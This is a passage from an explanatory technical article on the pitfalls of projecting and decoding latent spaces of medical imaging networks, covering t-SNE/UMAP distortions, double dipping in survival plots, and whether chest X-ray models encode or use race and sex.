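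A and D are the healthiest and the sickest patients, but someone who sees the arch might wrongly conclude that they share a property that B and C lack, and that the patients differ in two ways. The plot also places A closer to D (2.0) than to C (2.1), although C is closer to A in the chain.

Real data produce the same shape. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. The researchers used how often each pair of members disagreed as the distance between them, and compressed the larger distances because these are less reliable. They then plotted the members as points using multidimensional scaling, a related method. Each party formed a horseshoe. The researchers prove that evenly spaced points on a line produce this shape when only short distances are accurate,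 and they interpret each curve as a political ordering from left to right.

An arch can also hide a real second dimension. On a long strip, the solutions are waves along its length or across its width, and those with the longest wavelengths come first. If the strip is more than twice as long as it is wide, the second wave along the length comes before the first wave across the width. *LDLE* (2021) shows that eigenmaps draw a rectangle 16 times as long as it is wide as a parabola. By the same rule, the first 15 coordinates of that rectangle all describe its length. Adding patients would not help, because *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning* (2015) finds the same repetition in the limit of infinite data. *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (2019) develops a way to skip the repeated coordinates and choose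 the ones that add information.

Cluster sizes are no more reliable than distances on an eigenmap. When a few weak links connect two groups, the optimal solution gives every patient in a group nearly the same value. In de Bodt and colleagues' plot of mouse brain cells, whole classes of cells shrank almost to single points, even though other methods showed variation within them. The spacing also depends on how many patients of each kind the study recruited. *Manifold learning* (2023) explains that the density of the data biases the usual version of the method, and that normalizing the weights differently removes the bias.

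### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, wanted to stop points from crowding together in the middle of a plot. Their method, t-SNE, turns distances into probabilities of being neighbours. For patient $i$, the share that goes to patient $j$ is

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert \mathbf{z}_j-\mathbf{z}_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert \mathbf{z}_k-\mathbf{z}_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

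The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours per patient, and the software chooses each $\sigma_i$ to match it. Averaging the shares in both directions and dividing by the number of patients gives $P_{ij}$ for each pair. On the plot, where patient $i$ is at $\mathbf{y}_i$, the corresponding quantity $Q_{ij}$ is proportional to $1/(1+\lVert \mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert^2)$. The software moves the dots around to minimize

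$$\sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

This sum strongly penalizes a plot that separates true neighbours. A pair with $P = 0.01$ and $Q = 0.001$ adds 0.023 to it. If the plot instead puts two distant points side by side, so that $P = 0.001$ and $Q = 0.01$, the pair adds −0.002. The only penalty then is indirect, because all the $Q$ values must add up to 1 and a larger $Q$ for this pair leaves less for the others.

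Cluster sizes on the plot mean little because each patient has a separate $\sigma_i$. It is small for a patient in a tight group and large for a patient in a scattered one, so the two groups can look equally compact. The distance between two clusters doesn't show how different they are either. Once two groups share almost no neighbours, $P$ is close to zero between them whether they are moderately or extremely far apart.

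### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, built on the mathematics of eigenmaps. UMAP makes a weighted neighbour graph and then arranges the dots so that a similar graph, calculated from the plot, matches it. According to *An Analytical Survey on Recent Trends in High Dimensional Data Visualization* (2021), it minimizes the cross-entropy between the two. If $v_{ij}$ is the strength of a link in the latent space and $w_{ij}$ is its strength on the plot, both between 0 and 1, this amounts to minimizing

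$$\sum_{i<j}\left[v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}\right]$$

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. The pull is stronger than in t-SNE, which makes clusters look tighter and more distinct, so this added separation is not evidence about the patients.

Both t-SNE and UMAP can split continuous data into separate clusters. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue of different ages. The first eigenmap coordinate followed the age of the tissue, while UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasized separate clusters. In the human genome data, a child whose parents came from different continents could appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. A patient with features of two diseases might likewise look like a typical case of one.

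| Method | What it optimizes | Distances | Cluster sizes | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance kept by a flat shadow | Never too long, may be too short | Show the spread in two directions only | Real if visible, but some are hidden |
| Eigenmaps | Closeness of linked patients | Unreliable, though the order along a gradient may be right | Unreliable | Suggest few or weak links |
| t-SNE | Match between neighbour probabilities | Unreliable beyond near neighbours | Unreliable | Suggest separate groups, but not how separate |
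| UMAP | Match between neighbour graphs | Unreliable beyond near neighbours | Unreliable | As for t-SNE, and often exaggerated |

### Strong and weak clusters can look the same

How far a gap on a t-SNE plot can mislead is the subject of a set of proofs by Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For one patient, let $a$ be the average distance to others in the same cluster and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

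$$S = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 when the clusters are far apart and 0 when there is no separation. By the theorem, for any clustered dataset and any factor, there is another dataset whose average score is smaller by that factor, but t-SNE has exactly the same possible plots for both datasets at every perplexity.

The reason is that adding a constant to all the squared distances changes nothing. If the constant is $C$, every term in the formula for $P_{j|i}$, above and below the line, gets the same extra factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. For example, take two groups in which patients are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups, and add 100 to the squared distances:

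| | Within a group | Between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| After adding 100 | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 |

In the second dataset, all the points are almost equally far apart, but t-SNE draws the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues also did this with real measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Their altered dataset had much weaker clusters than the original, but the two plots were nearly impossible to tell apart. The order of the distances was unchanged, so each cell still had the same nearest neighbours. The plot correctly showed which cells were closest to each other, but not how much closer they were than other cells.

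Near-equal distances also make the plot unstable. When the researchers took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by about 1% in different ways, t-SNE produced very different plots.

These results apply less directly to a short latent code. The theorem allows the altered dataset to have one fewer dimension than it has points, or 301 for 302 patients. In a code of 13 numbers, at most 14 patients can be exactly equidistant from one another, so the most extreme impostors can't occur. Codes with hundreds of numbers are more vulnerable to impostors. Many researchers first reduce such codes with PCA, which removes the exact equivalence, but in Bergam and colleagues' simulations, clusters of very different strength could still produce similar plots.

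### Outliers and a single added point

A doctor might look at a projection to find a patient who is unlike all the others, perhaps because of a rare disease or a spoiled scan. t-SNE is a poor tool for this. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that in a t-SNE plot of many points this ratio can't exceed about 3.3, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In practice the ratio was seldom above 0.2.

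The limit comes from how t-SNE assigns neighbours. Each patient's shares $P_{j|i}$ must add up to 1, so even the most isolated patient has a full set of neighbours, and t-SNE has to place the patient near them. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 cases of fraud, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary customers, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP had the same fault and tended to put outliers deeper inside the clusters than t-SNE did.

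A point in the middle of a dataset can distort a projection more than one far away. One experiment used 400 points in two groups, each point described by 2,000 numbers, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When one point was added at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, most points are closer to the average than to any other point in their own group, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost all of them. The PCA plot hardly changed. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point, though several could still change the shape of its clusters.

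This risk also depends on the number of dimensions. In a code of 13 numbers, most patients will probably be closer to some other patients than to the average patient. The risk is more realistic with longer codes, but the researchers placed their points deliberately, and a hospital's data may contain no similar points.

### What the plots are good for

t-SNE does have a guarantee in the other direction. Linderman and Steinerberger, and separately Arora and colleagues, proved that if the data contain compact, well-separated clusters, t-SNE will show them. Bergam and colleagues accept this and object only to reasoning backwards from a clustered plot to clustered data. The guarantee also has limits, since other researchers have found real datasets with known clusters that t-SNE didn't show, and which didn't meet the conditions of the proofs.

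t-SNE is unaffected by a constant added to every squared distance, which can be an advantage. If every measurement contains independent random noise, the noise adds roughly the same amount to the squared distance between any two patients. With hundreds of noisy measurements, this amount can be much larger than the real differences. t-SNE removes it and may reveal groups that the raw distances obscure. A weak silhouette score therefore doesn't prove that a cluster on the plot is false.

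De Bodt and colleagues defend the plots as a way to find hypotheses, much as a biologist might notice something under a microscope and then design an experiment. Their own plots have led them to unexpected clusters of retracted papers, wrong labels, duplicated samples and differences between laboratory batches. They also point out that clustering attracts less criticism than the plots do, even though it can distort data more by forcing a continuum into separate groups.

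All of these uses still work if the first impression is wrong. A published figure is riskier because researchers may have chosen it from many. De Bodt and colleagues cite studies in which users treated the methods as black boxes and preferred plots that caught their eye, partly because the classes were well separated. They recommend that researchers report which methods and settings they tried, and never base a definite scientific claim on the plot alone.

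### Checking a projection

One simple check is to count how many neighbours survive. For each of $n$ patients, list the $k$ nearest in the latent space, $N_i$, and the $k$ nearest on the plot, $M_i$. The share preserved is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_i \cap M_i|}{k}$$

For 302 patients and $k = 10$, placing the dots at random would preserve about 3% of each patient's nearest neighbours. A second measure is the correlation between distances in the latent space and distances on the plot. In de Bodt and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four datasets, t-SNE preserved the most neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling preserved distances best. A plot can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a study should report both.

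The distance measure reveals the arch in the four-patient example. If true distance is the number of steps along the chain, its correlation with distance on the plot is 0.73. Using only the first coordinate raises the correlation to 0.94, so a line would represent the distances more accurately than the plane does. Another test for an arch is whether the square of the first coordinate predicts the second.

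Neither measure has a pass mark, because nobody knows the best score a plane could achieve for a given dataset. For comparison, researchers could simulate patients from a single cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real codes, and plot them with the same settings. If the simulated patients also form clusters, the clusters in the real plot are weak evidence of separate groups.

t-SNE and UMAP also need several runs. They improve an initial layout step by step and can get stuck in different arrangements, so a pattern that appears with only one random seed isn't worth interpreting. The perplexity or number of neighbours should vary too. Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient, since eigenmaps will draw the same misleading arch every time.

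If an expected group is missing from the plot, the cause may be the data, the neighbour graph or the drawing. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) examine the graph before drawing the plot. For each patient, they calculate precision (the share of link weight that goes to patients with the same label) and recall (the share of patients with that label to whom the patient is linked). If a patient has ten equally strong links, eight of them to people with the same diagnosis, and 49 others have that diagnosis, precision is 0.8 but recall is only 8/49, or 0.16. Precision alone would favour very small neighbourhoods, which can split a real group into fragments. If the graph captures the group but the plot doesn't show it, the drawing step is the cause. If the graph doesn't capture the group at any setting, the latent codes probably don't contain it in this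 form.

The most important tests use the full latent space instead of the plot. If a projection suggests two kinds of patient, researchers should look for them in that space, for instance by clustering the 13 numbers directly and checking whether the same groups form in resampled data. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running any clustering or regression on two-dimensional coordinates, because the results would reflect the projection's distortions as well as the data. New patients provide a stronger test. Standard eigenmaps and t-SNE have no formula for placing a new patient on an existing plot, but the encoder can give that patient a code, which researchers can compare with the groups in the latent space.

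## What follows when patients separate in a projection?

If patients on a projection separate by survival, sex or hospital, what we can infer depends on whether the network was trained on that property. 4Dsurvival was trained on survival times, so its codes would probably separate the training patients by survival even if nothing it learned applied to other patients. It was not given their sex or scan date, so separation by either would show that the motion data contain that information, but the risk score might still not depend on it.

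### Separation by survival

The risk score is a weighted sum of the 13 numbers in the latent code, and it had a C of 0.86 on the training patients. These patients therefore line up roughly in order of survival along one direction in the latent space. Eigenmaps do not use the weights, so the plot may not show that direction. If the plot does show a survival gradient, it adds little to the C of 0.86, because both come from the same patients. It is not known whether new patients would line up too.

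Overfitting can produce such an order even when the inputs are unrelated to survival. Each of the 302 patients has 11,514 inputs. Finding a weighted sum that gives every patient a chosen score means solving 302 equations with 11,514 unknowns, which is possible unless one patient's inputs are an exact combination of the others'. Some set of weights would therefore rank all 302 patients perfectly even if their survival times were assigned at random. 4Dsurvival had safeguards against overfitting, and its C stayed below 1.

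The safeguards only partly prevented overfitting. The network's C was 0.36 above chance before the bootstrap correction and 0.25 above chance after it, so almost a third of its advantage on these patients came from overfitting. The plot shows the same patients and the same final network, so the separation in it is inflated too. The corrected 0.25 is decent evidence that heart motion predicts survival, but that evidence comes from the bootstrap, not the plot.

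The 2018 preprint has the same problem with a p-value. Bello and colleagues split the patients at the final network's median risk score and compared the survival of the two halves (p < 0.0001). That p-value is valid only if the groups were formed without knowledge of who died, but the network had been trained on those patients' survival outcomes.

The colours cause a further difficulty. For censored patients they show the length of follow-up, and the training itself tends to sort patients by it. Differentiating the survival loss with respect to the score of a censored patient $j$ gives

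$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{surv}}}{\partial r_j} = \sum_{i\ \text{died},\ j \in R_i} \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{k \in R_i} e^{r_k}}$$

Every term is positive, so training pushes the score down once for each death that occurs while patient $j$ is under observation. The score of a patient followed for seven years is pushed down at nearly every death in the study, while that of a patient followed for two months is pushed down at only a few. The code can therefore reflect length of follow-up, even where that depends only on the scan date. The study closed in November 2017, so every patient with the colour for seven years or more was scanned by November 2010. A cluster of that colour could reflect long survival, old scans, or both.

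### Double dipping

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes "double dipping", which is using the same data to select something and then to analyse it. This distorts the results unless the statistic is independent of the selection.

A simulation from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows the effect. In it, a brain region responds equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. To find the region, the analyst selects points that respond more to A than to D. Some points pass because random noise raised their response to A. When the analyst then compares A with B in the same data, the response to A looks stronger (p < 0.01). This false difference disappears when the analyst uses independent data to choose the region.

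A closer relative of the heart-motion plot is partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), a projection that biologists often use to compare groups of samples. Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, set it beside PCA. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the table of measurements, with one row per patient and each column centred on zero, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of group labels. The first PCA direction is the leading eigenvector of $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}$, and the first PLS-DA direction is the leading eigenvector of

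$$\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}\,\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{X}$$

Only the second matrix includes the labels. Its only direction is $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$, so PLS-DA weights each measurement by its covariance with the label.

We can work out what this does to pure noise. Take $n$ patients in two equal groups, labelled 1 and −1, and $p$ independent random measurements with variance 1. The weight of measurement $j$ is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k y_k x_{kj}$, and patient $i$'s position on the plot is

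$$t_i = \frac{y_i}{n}\sum_j x_{ij}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\neq i} y_k \sum_j x_{kj}x_{ij}$$

The first term is about $p/n$ for one group and $-p/n$ for the other, because each patient helped to set the weights. The second term is random, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p/n}$. The two groups are therefore about $2\sqrt{p/n}$ standard deviations apart, even though they do not differ in anything. With 302 patients, the gap is 2 standard deviations for 302 measurements and 12 for 11,514. New patients did not help to set the weights, so the first term is missing for them and their two groups do not separate.

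These figures show how easily a projection fitted using the labels can separate groups, but they are not estimates for 4Dsurvival, which is a different method with strongly correlated inputs. In *Random Forest vs PLS on Random Data*, the blogger rmflight got perfect separation on a PLS-DA plot of 100 random samples. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, misclassified 57 of the same samples when it predicted each one's group using only trees that had not been trained on it.

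Clinical papers still print such plots, and some report the statistics needed to judge them. *Diagnosis-dependent metabolic reprogramming of follicular fluid* compared amino acids in the fluid around maturing eggs across four groups of women. Its PLS-DA plot shows partial clustering by diagnosis, but $Q^2$, which measures how well the model predicts samples left out of the fitting, was only slightly above zero for the first component, and the paper advises caution.

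### Three controls

Researchers can find out how much of a separation by outcome is real by repeating the plot under different conditions:

| What to plot | What it means if patients still separate by survival |
|---|---|
| Codes of held-out patients | The code carries information about survival that holds for new patients |
| Codes from a network retrained on shuffled survival data, coloured by the shuffled data | The procedure can produce this much separation by chance |
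| Codes from an untrained network with random weights | The motion data separate the patients without any learning |

The most direct test uses held-out patients. Bello and colleagues could have done this without any extra training, because each of their 100 bootstrap samples left out about 37% of the patients, or roughly 111 people, of whom about 31 died. The network trained on each sample can encode the patients left out of it, and a plot of their codes would avoid double dipping. The plots can't be merged because each network has its own latent space, but a summary measure, such as how similar neighbouring patients' survival is, can be averaged over all 100 networks.

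When shuffling the outcomes, researchers should keep each survival time together with the record of whether the patient died, so that the amount of censoring stays the same. Two tutorials for the statistics package mixOmics compare real and shuffled labels using gene activity in childhood tumours. In *PLS-DA on the SRBCT case study*, a PCA plot hardly separates the tumour types, but a supervised projection separates most of them well. In *SRBCT sPLS-DA Case Study (Permuted Labels)*, the same kind of projection with shuffled tumour types leaves large overlaps, so chance is a poor explanation for the original separation. Random labels gave perfect separation in the blogger's data and little in these, so a study needs to run the control on its own data and method.

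Comparison with an untrained network tests whether the separation is evidence of learning. Even random weights may pick up overall motion, so an untrained network could sort patients by survival to some extent. The separation would then be real, but it would not show that the trained network had learned discriminating features.

Even a plot that passes all three tests would mostly repeat what the concordance index on held-out patients already shows. It could also show how patients are grouped, for instance that high-risk patients form two groups with different kinds of motion, but Bello and colleagues make no claim of this kind.

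### Race in medical images

A disease detector isn't given the patient's race, so a separation by race can't come from overfitting to race labels and must come from information in the images. Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell race from a scan, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They used patients' self-reported race as labels for three collections of chest X-rays with more than 220,000 images each, along with CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks.

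The AUC for predicting race was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from a hospital that had not supplied the training data, up to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers then tested whether other differences between the groups explained the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses on the X-rays with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Networks trained on X-rays from a single hospital site or a single type of equipment still predicted race, so differences between machines are not the main explanation either.

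The team could not find where in the image the information was. Networks were usually almost as accurate when given only one ninth of an X-ray. They also stayed accurate on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. When the researchers covered the areas marked by saliency maps, accuracy fell but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above, so here too the maps did not locate all of the information.

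Heart ultrasound gave a different result. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The networks recognized sex well (AUC 0.85) and race poorly (0.63 to 0.71). The researchers then made the racial groups in the training data differ by sex or age. For example, they made 80% of the White patients men and 80% of the others women. As these imbalances grew, the AUC for race rose from 0.53 to 0.85. A network can therefore appear to recognize race when it has recognized another trait, such as sex or age, that differs between the racial groups in that dataset. The other factors that Gichoya and colleagues measured and tested do not explain their X-ray results, but an unmeasured one might.

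Gichoya and colleagues conclude that AI models can predict race and "appear to make use of this capability" to produce unequal outcomes. Their experiments don't support the second claim. A network trained to recognize race shows that the image contains information about race, and they note that they established no new disparities in performance.

### What projections of chest X-ray networks showed

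Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* whether networks trained to detect disease encode information about patients' race and sex, and whether they use it in their predictions. Their main network converts each X-ray into 1,024 numbers, from which it predicts 14 conditions. They trained it on 76,205 X-rays from Stanford, tested it on another 38,240, and repeated the work on a second set of X-rays from Boston.

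They first froze the trained encoder, meaning that they kept its weights fixed, and trained a new last layer to predict race from the code. Gichoya and colleagues had used the same kind of test. For comparison, Glocker and colleagues did the same with three other encoders, which gave these AUCs on the Stanford data:

| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
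| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

An encoder trained without medical images did as well as the disease network when a new layer was added to each to predict race from X-rays. The encoder's training can't have taught it to look for race in X-rays, but its features were rich enough for the new layer to find it. A successful test therefore doesn't show that the disease network learned information about race, let alone used it, though a failed test would suggest that the features don't contain that information in a form the new layer can use.

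The researchers also used PCA and t-SNE to plot the codes of 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each racial group. Patients with and without disease separated clearly, and younger patients clustered among those with no finding. Neither race nor sex formed a visible pattern. Yet a new last layer trained on the same codes predicted sex with an AUC above 0.90.

To look for differences too small to see, they applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the first four principal components. The test compares two groups by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

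$$D = \max_t |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|$$

Here $F_1(t)$ and $F_2(t)$ are the shares of each group with a value of at most $t$. For two groups of 1,000 patients, a gap of about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level before correcting for multiple tests. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a shift of only 0.15 standard deviations, which is too small to notice on a scatter plot. In the test, Black patients differed from the other two groups on the second component (p < 0.0001), but there was no significant difference between men and women on any of the four components, so even a sensitive test missed information that the full code contained.

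Another of their networks, trained to predict disease, race and sex together, shows the opposite case. Sex became the main source of variation in its code. Men and women separated clearly on the first component, while disease appeared mostly on the second and race on the third and fourth. This separation by sex hardly affected how well the network detected disease, with AUCs within about 0.01 of the original.

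### Why the plot and the prediction can disagree

An invented example shows how both mismatches arise. The code has three uncorrelated numbers, the images come from two scanners, and the risk score is $z_2 + 5z_3$.

| Number in the code | Standard deviation | Difference between scanners | Difference between men and women | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| $z_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
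| $z_3$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 5 |

A PCA plot shows $z_1$ and $z_2$, because they vary most. The two scanners form separate clusters on it, while the sexes overlap completely. But the scanner has no effect on the score, because $z_1$ has a weight of zero. The sexes differ by $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$ points, which means about 4.5 times the hazard if the score is a log hazard, as in a Cox model. Someone relying on the plot would worry about the scanner and overlook sex.

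The difference in score would still not prove that the network uses sex itself. The number $z_3$ could measure heart size, which differs between men and women and may matter for survival in both.

The numbers a model uses for a prediction can also encode information that doesn't affect it. If the score is $z_1 + z_2$ and the scanners differ by 3 in $z_1$ and −3 in $z_2$, the differences cancel and the score is the same for either scanner, even though both numbers contribute to the score and both reveal the scanner. Glocker and colleagues use a similar example, with colours and shapes, to argue that finding an attribute in the code is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it.

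### Foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, whose codes are then used for many different tasks. These codes have to serve purposes the developers don't yet know, so they are likely to keep more information about the patient than any single task needs.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, applied the same plots and tests to a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They compared men with women, and each pair of racial groups, on the three components that mostly captured disease. The difference was significant in 10 of the 12 comparisons, versus 4 for their earlier disease network. The three components accounted for 37% of the variance in the foundation model's codes and 53% in the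 disease network's.

Disease detectors built on the foundation model also performed less evenly across patient groups. The researchers measured performance as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For fluid around the lungs, this figure was 10.7% to 11.6% lower in Black patients than the average over all groups. For recognizing an X-ray without findings, it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower in women. The researchers conclude that the model may be unsafe for clinical use, and the performance gaps support that conclusion better than the projections do. But the comparison can't show that the model's encoding of race and sex caused the gaps, because the two models differed in many other ways and the detectors built on the foundation model were worse overall.

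Later work confirms that such information is common. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained to detect disease in X-rays, eye photographs and skin images all encode age, race or sex. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a simple classifier applied to a foundation model's codes for 480 chest X-rays recovered such characteristics better than three experienced radiologists.

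Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, went on to measure use. They took 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients and the codes of six models whose training data did not overlap with these. For each of 24 characteristics, including 20 illnesses from the patients' records, they removed from the code everything that a linear regression could predict from the characteristic. If $\mathbf{X}$ holds the codes and $\hat{\mathbf{X}}(a)$ the part predictable from characteristic $a$, they retrained the last layer on $\mathbf{X} - \hat{\mathbf{X}}(a)$ and recorded how much worse it detected ten findings:

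$$\text{dependence} = \mathrm{AUC}\big(\mathbf{X}\big) - \mathrm{AUC}\big(\mathbf{X} - \hat{\mathbf{X}}(a)\big)$$

| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the code | Average loss after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these to read but contributed almost nothing. Heart failure was harder to read and had the largest effect of all 24 characteristics. This makes medical sense because heart failure enlarges the heart and puts fluid in the lungs, and both are among the ten findings. Across characteristics, how strongly each was associated with a finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in dependence.

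The procedure has two weaknesses. First, it removes only linear information, so a small neural network could still recover sex from the altered codes with an AUC of 0.97. The researchers therefore repeated the removal with a nonlinear method for five characteristics and got the same ranking. Second, the new last layer can make up for the loss with other information, as in deletion tests with retraining. The experiment therefore shows that the models hardly need a linear signal for sex or race to detect these findings, but they may still use one.

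### Which tests settle use

For a network whose last step is a weighted sum, no retraining is needed. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the difference between the average codes of two groups. The difference between their average scores is exactly

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{d} = w_1d_1 + w_2d_2 + \dots + w_kd_k$$

If the result is zero, the average separation between the groups has no effect on the average score, however wide it looks on a plot. If it isn't zero, the score uses something that differs between the groups, and researchers still have to find out what. For 4Dsurvival, the calculation would take 13 multiplications for each characteristic, such as sex or an early scan date.

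To do that, researchers need to change one property and leave the rest alone. They can change the scanner by scanning the same people in two machines on the same day. If the model's scores for each person differ more between the machines than between two scans on one machine, the model uses something about the scanner. Researchers can also swap a mark on the film, as in the COVID-19 study, but they can't change only a patient's sex or race in an X-ray. They can instead compare patients matched on age, disease and body size, though some unmeasured difference may remain.

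A less direct approach is to compare models that encode a characteristic to different degrees. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests whether unfairness rises with the strength of the encoding. If it does, the model is probably using that characteristic as a shortcut.

None of this replaces measuring errors in each group. Glocker and colleagues set one threshold for all the Stanford patients and found that the disease network wrongly classified 23% of the Black patients who had findings as having none, against a target of 20%. The excess disappeared when they resampled the test patients to match the groups in age and disease prevalence, but the network still detected a smaller share of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients (72%) than in White patients (78%). A model can also have such gaps without depending on race. In Kim and colleagues'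 data, the AUC differed by 0.071 on average between the best and worst racial groups, and removing the linear signal for race reduced this only to 0.070.

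## Can decoding the latent space show more than plotting it?

A projection can place a high-risk patient at the edge of the plot, but the dot's position doesn't show whether the patient's heart is thickened, stretched or slow to relax. A decoder such as the one in 4Dsurvival can show this. It accepts any list of 13 numbers as a code, even one that belongs to no patient, so researchers can change a code, decode it and see how the heart changes. The two real patients shown beside the heart-motion projection may differ in many ways unrelated to risk. Decoding two versions of one patient's code avoids that problem.

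### How to move through the latent space

To find out what one number in the code represents, researchers use latent traversal:

1. Start from the average code or from one patient's code.
2. Change one number in steps, for example from three standard deviations below its average to three above, and leave the others alone.
3. Decode the code at every step and compare the results.

A traversal shows how the decoded heart changes as the number changes, but not whether the number affects the score. The hearts at the ends of the sequence may also be unrealistic. If the number follows a bell curve, only about one patient in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the average.

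To see what changes as risk rises, researchers move the whole code at once. When the score is a weighted sum of the code, $r = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z}$, the shortest step that raises it by $\Delta$ is

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \frac{\Delta}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

Decoding $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ shows the same heart at two levels of risk. Comparing them shows the direction and timing of the motion, which the regression map does not.

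A counterfactual is an altered version of a patient's image or mesh that gets a different prediction. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) requires a counterfactual to look real, differ as little as possible from the original, and be consistent with what the classifier has learned. If the model is a weighted sum, the formula above gives the necessary change to the code, with $\Delta$ set to the distance to the threshold for high risk. For other models, software searches for a suitable change, or researchers train a separate network to produce one. Researchers then run the model on the decoded image and discard the image if the prediction hasn't changed.

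The direction can also represent a clinical concept that doctors already have a name for. For chest X-rays, *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) finds such a direction in the latent space and moves the code along it.

### Features that change together

The shortest step can produce a heart that rarely occurs. Suppose a code has two numbers, septum movement and outer-wall movement. Each has a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the score is −2 times the septum value. The shortest way to raise the score by 2 is to lower the septum value by 1 and leave the outer-wall value unchanged. But in patients whose septum value is 1 below average, the mean outer-wall value is 0.8 below average.

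Researchers who want a more typical heart can use the covariance matrix of the codes, $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$:

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \frac{\Delta}{\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{w}}\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{w}$$

This step lowers the septum by 1 and the outer wall by 0.8, and the score again rises by 2. The list $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{w}$ is the activation pattern of the latent code. Decoding along it shows how patients with higher scores tend to differ, including in features the model ignores, while decoding along $\mathbf{w}$ shows what the model uses, including any suppressors. A study that publishes decoded hearts should state which direction it used, because the outer wall changes only along $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{w}$.

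### A model of dangerous heart rhythms

*Multimodal explainable artificial intelligence identifies patients with non-ischaemic cardiomyopathy at risk* (Kolk, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues, 2024) combined latent traversal with heatmaps. The study included 289 patients with weak hearts and an implanted defibrillator, a device that stops dangerous heart rhythms. The researchers wanted to predict who would need the device within a year, and 26 patients did. One autoencoder compressed each patient's MRI scan into 256 numbers, and another compressed the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, into 32. A separate model predicted risk from these codes and clinical data. In 103 patients from a second hospital, this model had an AUC of 0.84, but only six of them had an event, and the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 0.96.

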